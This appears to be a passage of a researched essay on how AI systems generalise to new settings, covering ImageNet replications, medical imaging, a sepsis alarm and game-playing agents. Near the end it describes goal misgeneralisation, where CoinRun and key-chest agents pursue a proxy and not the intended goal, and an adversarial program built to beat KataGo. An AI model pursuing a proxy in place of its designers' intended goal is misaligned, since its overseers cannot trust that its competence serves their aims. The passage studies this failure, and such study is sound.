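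Training rewards correct answers, whatever produced them, and standard training methods favour simple rules, so a model can learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. A model trained on ordinary photographs may recognise cows by the grass around them, and something similar happened with hospital X-rays that carried a metal marker. Collecting more photographs may not help, because most cows do stand on grass. In a hypothetical road example, one car recognises a closed lane by its cones and another by the maintenance truck usually parked there. Their records would be identical until a crew drove the truck away and left the cones, and the second car failed to recognise the closure.

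Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should never credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its score. This is a sensible default for test designers, though a system may have the ability even when a shortcut would also pass the test. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they lose much less than machines do when that context is missing.

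### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The demonstration used a very simple network. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location shortcut, because its designers built in the assumption that position doesn't matter. Nothing in the training pictures supported that assumption over the alternatives.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, show that some such assumption is always necessary. Suppose a learner knows the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions and has to predict the answer to one more. If every possible list of 101 answers is equally likely, then half of the lists that match the hundred known answers end in "yes" and half end in "no", so every method of prediction is right half the time on average.

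The result also applies to methods for choosing a learning algorithm. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a hypothetical scientist who compares several algorithms by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of the data as a test, and then uses the winner. Without assumptions about the world, there is no reason to prefer this scientist's predictions to those of a colleague who chooses from the same algorithms in another way, even by picking the one that did worst.

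The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems with equal weight, and in a world drawn that way the past would be no guide to anything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that the tasks we care about come from a universe with particular laws of physics, and are nothing like an even sample of every conceivable problem. So the theorems don't show that general intelligence is impossible, as some critics have concluded, or that no algorithm is better than another in practice. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) adds that many standard algorithms take a set of assumptions as an input, along with the data. One can justify such an algorithm relative to those assumptions by showing that it does as well as possible if they hold.

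The theorems rule out any argument for transfer from data alone. Skill transfers when both environments have the structure the learner assumes, and an assumption that helps with one task may hurt with another. For example, ignoring position helps a learner name an object but leaves it unable to judge which lane a lorry is in.

### Averages and rare cases

A machine can lose its lead over people without meeting anything new, simply because the mix of cases changes. Suppose it errs in 0.1 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones, while a person errs in 0.3 per cent of both. If rare cases are 0.5 per cent of the total, the machine's average error is

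0.995 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.20 per cent

and it beats the person. If rare cases are 2 per cent of the total, the average is

0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.50 per cent

and it loses. The machine handles each kind of case exactly as before. The two are level when rare cases make up about 1 per cent.

Real people, unlike the person in this example, surely do worse in unusual conditions too. But even if the person erred in 5 per cent of the rare cases, the machine would still fall behind once rare cases exceeded about 1.3 per cent of the total. The average also hides the machine's weakness while the machine is ahead. A test of 1,000 cases with the first mix would contain about five rare ones, and the machine would fail about one of them, which looks like bad luck.

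A claim of human-level performance therefore depends on how much weight each kind of case gets. In a driving record, each kind of case is weighted by the miles the cars happened to drive in it, but anyone defining intelligence in general has to choose the weights.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every environment that a computer program could describe. They start from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turn it into a weighted sum:

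Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The agent *π* is whatever chooses the actions, *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of allowed environments. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in *μ*, which is at most 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

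Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it was superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. They argue that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher. They are unsure whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. This makes the measure an odd basis for any claim about human-level performance.

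The main objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute *K* in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside and offers a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter's reply, which seems fair, is that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every regularity. Testers can likewise estimate the score from a sample of environments.

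Legg and Hutter have more trouble with the weights, which depend on the length of the program needed to describe each environment. That length depends on the reference machine that runs the program, and changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple, but they had found no elegant solution. Even with a perfect choice of machine, the streets of a real city would take an enormous program to describe, so they would have almost no weight. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could drive in Pittsburgh, although it would be good evidence of flexibility.

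### Chollet's measure

Chollet thinks an absolute scale of this kind is a mistake. Human intelligence is itself specialised, in his view. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but if they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple mechanical rule. He therefore limits the measure to a chosen scope of tasks, normally ones that matter to people, and asks how efficiently a system acquires skill at them:

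*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ *ω*<sub>*T*</sub> *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*C*</sub> Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it and *ω* is the value we put on reaching that level. The sum covers every course of training *C* that gets the system to that level, weighted by its probability. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *E* is the relevant new information it received in training. *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is the share of an adequate solution that the system's starting state and the simplest perfect solution to the training cases do not provide. If that training solution is good enough for the later cases, *GD* is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

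Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a *GD* of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needs experience of 1.1, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Chollet's measure therefore rates the first system three times as high as the second, although an ordinary test would rate them equal.

Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because developers can raise a program's skill by supplying more of either. A program could store a huge number of past situations with the right response to each, and look up the nearest match. With unlimited examples, it would master any video game while barely generalizing. Chollet thought in 2019 that neural networks worked in much the same way, and that it was impractical to cover enough situations for a car to drive anywhere. He cited work in which 30 million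 training situations were too few. Driverless taxis have since gone into service in limited areas, but their performance there isn't enough to determine how much of their skill comes from the knowledge and experience developers supplied.

Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a very large table of answers, provided it succeeds widely. A passenger in a self-driving car that already knows the city well should probably agree. Chollet's question about learning efficiency becomes important when the company wants to open in another city, because efficiency determines how much the system has to relearn.

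The main objection to Chollet's approach is that it may be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that his benchmark, ARC-AGI, risks measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC-AGI differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet answers that he is offering a useful definition, not the only true one, and that a good benchmark should have statistical evidence that success on it correlates with success at real tasks. This answer supports his definition more than his puzzles, which still need that evidence. His formula also has the same practical defect as Legg and Hutter's because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs.

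### What has to come from experiment

To apply this mathematics, researchers have to measure how often rare cases occur in a particular place and how a particular system handles them. They also have to find out which rule the system learned, usually by testing it on cases where the intended clue and the convenient one no longer occur together, as in the test that swapped the positions of the stars and moons.

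Geirhos and colleagues recommend that a test of this kind should have a clear shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Requiring difficulty makes sense for exposing shortcuts, but a collection of such tests will exaggerate how often a change of setting does harm, because researchers left out the changes that models handled well. To estimate how a system will do in a new hospital or city, researchers need cases from that hospital or city, including the easy ones.

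## Image recognition on new photographs and in new hospitals

The mildest change researchers can make to a test is to build it again with new examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, using similar search terms and upload dates. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked out the ones that showed a given category, such as goldfish. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. The researchers chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test, and called the new test ImageNetV2.

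Every model did worse on the new pictures. With one guess per picture, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent for the best model and from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is only about one point, too small to explain these drops. With five guesses per picture, the best model lost six points, roughly what the field had gained in five years.

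One suspect was overfitting. Developers had been adjusting their models to score well on the same test pictures for almost a decade. If that explained the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most adjustment behind them. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, the scores lay close to a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new pictures were a little harder. They drew two more test sets from the same pool, favoring pictures that more workers had picked. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the matched set, 3.2 below on the stricter one, and 2.1 above on the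 set of the clearest pictures. They had checked the labels in all three sets.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the new set's greater difficulty, despite its matched selection frequencies, mostly to chance. Only about ten workers saw each picture, so some unclear pictures got a high selection frequency by luck, and the Flickr pool contained many more unclear pictures than ImageNet did. They compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, even though those coins will still land heads only about half the time afterwards. When 40 new workers looked at each picture, they selected the original pictures 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained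 unexplained.

Labels also affect the scores. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to pictures that show several valid objects, which are more common in ImageNetV2. Wrong labels are also more common among the pictures that models fail on. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72 per cent on all the ImageNetV2 pictures tested and 23 per cent on those selected by one screen for difficulty. They averaged 45 per cent on the selected pictures with verified labels.

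### People on the old and new photographs

If the new pictures are harder, people might also do worse on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five people, all co-authors of the paper, whereas the usual 5.1 per cent figure comes from one person. The five practised on 3,000 pictures from the original ImageNet, had a 400-page guide to the categories, and could look at 100 example photographs of each. Each person then labelled 2,000 pictures, half from the original test and half from the new one, shuffled together, at a median of 26 seconds per picture. An answer counted as correct if it named anything the picture showed.

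| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A, the least accurate | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The models lost between 5 and 8 points, even with the more generous scoring, while no person's score changed by more than 1. FixRes beat Person A by 3.6 points on the original photographs but trailed by 1.5 on the new ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With Person A as the benchmark, a claim that FixRes had reached human-level performance would have been true on the original photographs but doubtful on the new ones, even though the two sets were meant to be equivalent.

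Three of the five had reviewed the test pictures more than six months earlier, which could have helped them, but the other two had never seen the pictures and their scores held up just as well. People could also spend as long as they liked on a picture, and one took up to 40 minutes. Crowd workers had found the new pictures slightly less clear, so the result shows that trained people with time to look can handle the extra difficulty, but not that an untrained person could do so at a glance.

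People and models also made mistakes on different kinds of pictures. The five people had ten errors in common, nine on pictures of dogs and one on a picture of a monkey. The 72 models had 27 errors in common, 19 of them on pictures of objects, such as a cup or a nail. On objects alone, the best person scored 99.8 per cent on ImageNetV2 and FixRes scored 89.1 per cent.

### Odd angles and distorted pictures

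Photographs on Flickr mostly show things the way people like to photograph them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this bias by paying nearly 6,000 crowd workers to photograph objects at home. An app randomly assigned each worker one of four rooms, an orientation for the object, and one of three camera angles. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 kinds of household object and include scenes such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

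Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 categories. Seven people got about 95 per cent, but that figure is preliminary, and they were answering a slightly different question, which objects were present in the scene. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst viewpoints. When the researchers kept only the favourable conditions, most of the loss disappeared. The networks could recognise a chair, it seems, mainly when it stood like a chair. (Ali Borji later showed that cropping the pictures to the object recovers part of the loss, so clutter contributed as well.)

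A little training on the new pictures didn't solve the problem. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of one network on ObjectNet pictures, its accuracy rose from 29 to 39 per cent with eight pictures per category, and to 50 per cent with 64. On other collections, eight pictures had typically added about 37 points.

ObjectNet changes many things at once, whereas Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, distorted ordinary pictures in twelve controlled ways, such as blurring, rotating or adding noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison fair, because the networks process a picture in a single pass and cannot look again. People and three standard networks did about equally well when only the colours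 changed. People did better under the other distortions, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and one kind of noise. One network answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise.

The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. Networks trained on uniform noise also failed on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even a network trained on eight kinds of picture scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the noise left out of its training, where guessing gives about 6 per cent and training on that noise gave over 70. Training on one distortion sometimes helped slightly with another and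 sometimes hurt, and in the hardest cases it made almost no difference.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues (2021) tested many models on pairs of old and new settings, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. In most pairs, a model's accuracy in the old setting predicted its accuracy in the new one very well, regardless of the model's design.

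Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Every picture has a difficulty and every network a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty:

chance of a right answer = Φ(skill − difficulty)

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If difficulties also follow a bell curve, converting each accuracy back into such a distance puts all the networks on a straight line. When the new pictures are harder but equally varied, every network moves down by the same distance. A move of 0.34 lowers an accuracy of 82.9 per cent to 73 and one of 56.5 per cent to 43. The measured accuracies were 72.2 per cent for the best model and 44.0 per cent for AlexNet, so a single shift describes both drops rather well. The shift also explains why better networks lost fewer points. This account doesn't fit people,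 whose accuracy hardly changed, so what is difficult for a network cannot be quite the same as what is difficult for a person.

Effective robustness, a term from Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), is the amount by which a model's score on the new test exceeds the line's prediction. By the ImageNetV2 formula, a model that scores 80 per cent on the old test should score 68.6 on the new one. If it scores 72, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. The measure separates models whose skill carries over unusually well from those that are just better everywhere. A model can have high effective robustness and still do poorly on both tests.

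The line helps a buyer choose between two systems, because the one that performs better in the original setting will usually perform better in a new one. But the buyer can't predict how much performance either system will lose until someone has tested a few models in the new setting and fitted the line to their results.

### Larger and more varied training data

Taori and colleagues tested about 200 models and found that hardly anything except training on larger and more varied data made a model more accurate on new photographs than its ImageNet score predicted. The clearest example came a year later with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One version of CLIP scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's own examples. ResNet-101, an older network trained on those examples, had the same score, but on ObjectNet it scored 32.6 per cent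 and CLIP scored 72.3. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes one at a time and attributed CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training pictures, not to their captions.

Tests on distorted pictures gave a similar result. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images. The models had learned from between one million and about a billion pictures, and the amount of data mattered more than the models' design. By then, the best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. However, people again had only a fifth of a second to look at each picture, and might have done better with more time.

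Models that were as accurate as people did not necessarily make the same mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each get 95 per cent of pictures right. Even if their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of pictures. Error consistency measures only the agreement beyond this. If they agreed on 95 per cent, it would be (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. A model can thus match people's accuracy and still fail on pictures that people find easy, which matters wherever someone has to anticipate its mistakes.

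Training on more data may also make a test less new. A collection of 400 million web pictures surely includes greyscale photographs and sketches, so a good score on them may show only that the model was trained on similar images. Fanfei Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem with LAION-C, a test that uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers. This is a real change since 2018, and the claim that networks cannot cope with unfamiliar distortions is now out of date.

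Some gaps lasted longer. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people clearly beat most of the networks tested, though not Google's Gemini. When people had less time to look, they became about as fragile as the networks. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* measures a picture's difficulty by the shortest time people need to see it to recognise it, and reports that nearly 90 per cent of performance on current benchmarks comes from pictures that are easy for people. Matching the human baseline on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that a model can recognise hard pictures.

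### X-rays from another hospital

One of the exceptions to Miller's line was a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with nearly equal accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals could differ widely on slides from a new one, so accuracy on the familiar slides was a poor guide even for choosing which model to buy. Doctors use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from elsewhere.

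John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 in Indiana. The networks performed significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of five comparisons.

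Part of the 0.931 had little to do with lungs. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent at the NIH, and a network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Consider a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score. Roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only 20 per cent of the other X-rays did. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

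0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

Testing the network on the same two hospitals could not expose this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia more common in the data from one of them, the network scored higher at both hospitals but did no better in Indiana. The study did not measure how radiologists' performance changes between hospitals, so the network's drop in Indiana can't be compared with theirs.

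Alice Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical scans that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them, but only 21 lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The review covers only published algorithms that had such a test, and untested ones may do worse.

### A sepsis alarm

Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm from the records company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based on patients' records rather than images. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the setting they examined, it went off in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

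This was mostly a failure of the model, since it didn't depend on nurses taking good photographs or on a fast connection. The move to Michigan may explain the failure, but so may the definition of sepsis onset, which differed between Epic and the Michigan researchers. A model that uses doctors' orders can also score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect an infection. Later work at Michigan found that the alarm scored much better when predictions made after doctors suspected an infection were counted. Such an alarm could keep a high AUC in a new hospital without giving staff any new information. Patients whom the alarm caught and doctors had not treated in time made up only 7 per cent of the Michigan sepsis patients.

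A different sepsis system, developed at Johns Hopkins, has better evidence behind it. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients were not assigned at random, so the difference may exist because clinicians who respond quickly also give better care. The result also depends on whether clinicians respond to the alerts, which no test on old records can measure.

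### Clinics, cameras and trials

In earlier tests, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease performed about as well as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it at eleven clinics in Thailand and interviewed them. The nurses normally sent photographs of patients' retinas to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The system could answer within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21 per cent) because they were not clear enough to grade.

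Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, so many pictures came out dim or blurred. When the system refused a picture, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in it. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because of the trouble a referral might cause them. These problems don't show that the system would have misread the pictures. Refusing bad pictures is a sensible limit, like a car's operational design domain, but the developers set it without knowing how many ordinary patients would fall outside it.

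The same technology later did well in Thailand, where Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used it to screen more than 7,600 patients at nine clinics, with specialists checking its results. It was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, compared with 93.5 per cent for the specialists who reviewed the pictures. It caught 91.4 per cent of the cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists. A system that had struggled in Thai clinics could match specialists there once the pictures were good enough to grade.

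The strongest evidence of success comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In the ordinary arm, two radiologists read each scan, while in the software arm, a program sorted the scans by risk and a second radiologist read only the riskiest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the software arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 per cent less reading. In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied about 460,000 women at twelve sites and found a detection rate 17.6 per cent higher with a different program, though radiologists there chose when to use it. Radiologists still read the scans in both countries, so neither study measured how the software would do alone.

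## Game-playing systems when the game changes

A new hospital differs from the old one in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference made a program's accuracy fall. In a video game, researchers can move one object by a few pixels and change nothing else. Game-playing programs are called agents, and most learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results.

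The usual test is a set of about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced that a single design, the deep Q-network, had learned 49 of them from only the pixels and the score, and played at a level comparable to a professional games tester.

### The human-normalised score

A score of 21 wins a game of Pong, while a beginner at Space Invaders can get over a thousand points. To compare results across games, researchers convert each one into a human-normalised score:

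(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. An agent that matches that score gets 0 per cent, and one that matches the reference person's score gets 100 per cent.

In Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, an agent called Rainbow-IQN averaged 7,385 points at Space Invaders. Random play gets 136 and the human tester got 1,669, so the agent's score is

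(7,385 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 4.73, or 473 per cent

The world record is 621,535. With the record holder as the reference person, the same play is worth

(7,385 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent

The tester had practised each game for only about two hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the result a beginner's baseline. Their agent's median score was about 3 per cent when measured against the world records available for 58 of the games, and it beat the record in four. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same objection to a later claim of superhuman performance, based on an agent beating the usual human baseline in all 57 games of a standard set.

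A world record is a harsh reference, though. It is the best result from a very large number of players, and the record holders often played for hours, while many tests of agents stopped after 30 minutes. (Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit.)

The formula also produces extreme scores when the tester barely beat random play. In Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,668 points and random play scores 15,721, so every 1,947 points adds 100 percentage points to an agent's percentage score. On this scale, the world record is more than 4.5 million per cent. One such game can dominate the mean across all games, which is a good reason to report the median.

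### Altering a game the agent knows

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained two agents on the ordinary game, then tested them on altered versions without further training. A3C, a standard design, learns which button to press for each picture. The researchers' own Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, then plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

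| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the ordinary game, so raising the paddle did not hurt its performance. Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on the ordinary game. They trained it on 200,000 frames (single screen images), while 200 million is now common in Atari research, so A3C may have played even the ordinary game badly. They say that people have no trouble with these variations, but they did not test any people.

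Another of their experiments avoids the doubt about training, because both agents trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of some colours gave a point and others took one away. The colours were scattered at random during training, but in the test the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good half and averaged 5.8 points, while the two versions of A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8 and 1.6. Scores varied a lot from game to game, but this experiment is better evidence that A3C had not learned which bricks were worth hitting.

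In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an adjustable copy of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies, and earns points for visiting each of 88 line segments for the first time. The researchers trained a more advanced version of the deep Q-network on the normal start. When they filled in one segment beforehand, which put the player slightly closer to finishing, the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its original level. After changes like this, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it.

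An agent might score lower on an altered game only because that game is harder, so Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered version. An agent trained with one to four segments filled in got 77 per cent of the normal reward, and one trained with a random starting place got 90 per cent. The original agent's collapse in these two versions was therefore mostly a failure of transfer. But even an agent trained with enemies removed got only 14 per cent, so a poor result in that version is weak evidence about transfer.

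This is partly because Atari games are deterministic. The same button presses from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can score well by nearly memorizing a good sequence. Witty and colleagues made another agent take 50 random actions at the beginning of each training game, which forced it to play from many positions. Its reward nearly doubled in all the altered versions. Training the original agent for longer on the usual start made it slightly worse at the altered versions.

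### Simpler games for agents and people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of agent on 17 games and on altered versions of them, most of which were easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars don't move, and one version of Kangaroo has no monkeys or falling coconuts. After training on 200 million frames, every kind of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered versions. During training, the games sometimes randomly repeated the agent's previous action, so the agents could not have memorized a fixed sequence.

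In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that agents playing Pong had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer-controlled opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. When they hid the opponent or changed its movements, the agents played worse. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at them would have thought the agent was watching the right things.

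Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people online to play 15 of the games, one game each. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one altered version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. One of those two was Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze that was not obviously simpler. IMPALA, the best of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

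This is strong evidence that the agents had learned something narrower than the game, but weaker evidence about how they compare with people. The researchers chose these 15 versions because most agents did worse on them and people were expected to cope, so the results don't show how often a random change would hurt an agent. People always played the altered version last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not learn during the test. The study also measured each player's change from their own earlier score. IMPALA fell from a very high level, and its average across all the altered versions was still above the usual expert baseline. It could have lost half its points and still outscored the volunteers on some of the altered games.

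The same researchers tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents. One design, which chooses its actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30 per cent of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops, so recognising objects was not the only difficulty.

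### Practice on thousands of levels

These agents had trained on only one version of each game, so they may not have needed to learn anything more general. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to find out how much variety an agent needs, and introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In this simple running and jumping game in the style of Sonic, the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

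A program generates each level from a number called a seed. Researchers can train an agent on, say, the levels from seeds 1 to 500 and test it on levels it has never seen. An agent trained on few levels can learn each layout separately, and it then does well on those levels but much worse on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found a substantial gap in performance between familiar and new levels when agents had trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000. A person can learn a game like this in minutes, partly because they already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls mean danger.

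Procgen, which Cobbe and others released a year later, extended the method to 16 games. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, performance on the training levels also improved once the training set was large enough. Practice on some levels helped agents with others, which is positive transfer within the game.

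Training on more levels can close the gap because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, but it does not prepare an agent for kinds of levels the generator never makes.

### The coin in a different place

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to get the coin earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach the end. Similarly, the rules for shape and location gave the same answers for the stars and moons. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) separated the two CoinRun rules by putting the coin in a random place. The trained agent still jumped the pits and dodged the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

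Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's skill carries over to a new setting but the goal its designers intended does not. (An agent's "goal" here is shorthand for the result its behaviour reliably leads to.) In Amidar, by contrast, the agent could no longer play. Someone has to watch the agent to tell the two failures apart, because missing the coin and falling into a pit both score nothing.

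Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in a game where keys open chests and only the chests bring a reward. During training there were fewer keys than chests, so it made sense to collect every key. When they changed the game to have more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels reduces the problem. This is easy for designers who know that the coin's position is a misleading clue, but in a messier setting they may not know which two things have always occurred together. A driverless car that drives smoothly through a closed construction zone, in lane and at the right speed, looks from the outside like the agent running past the coin, but it may have failed to see the closure.

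### Strong Go programs and strange opponents

The game can stay the same while the opponent changes. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to play at a superhuman level.

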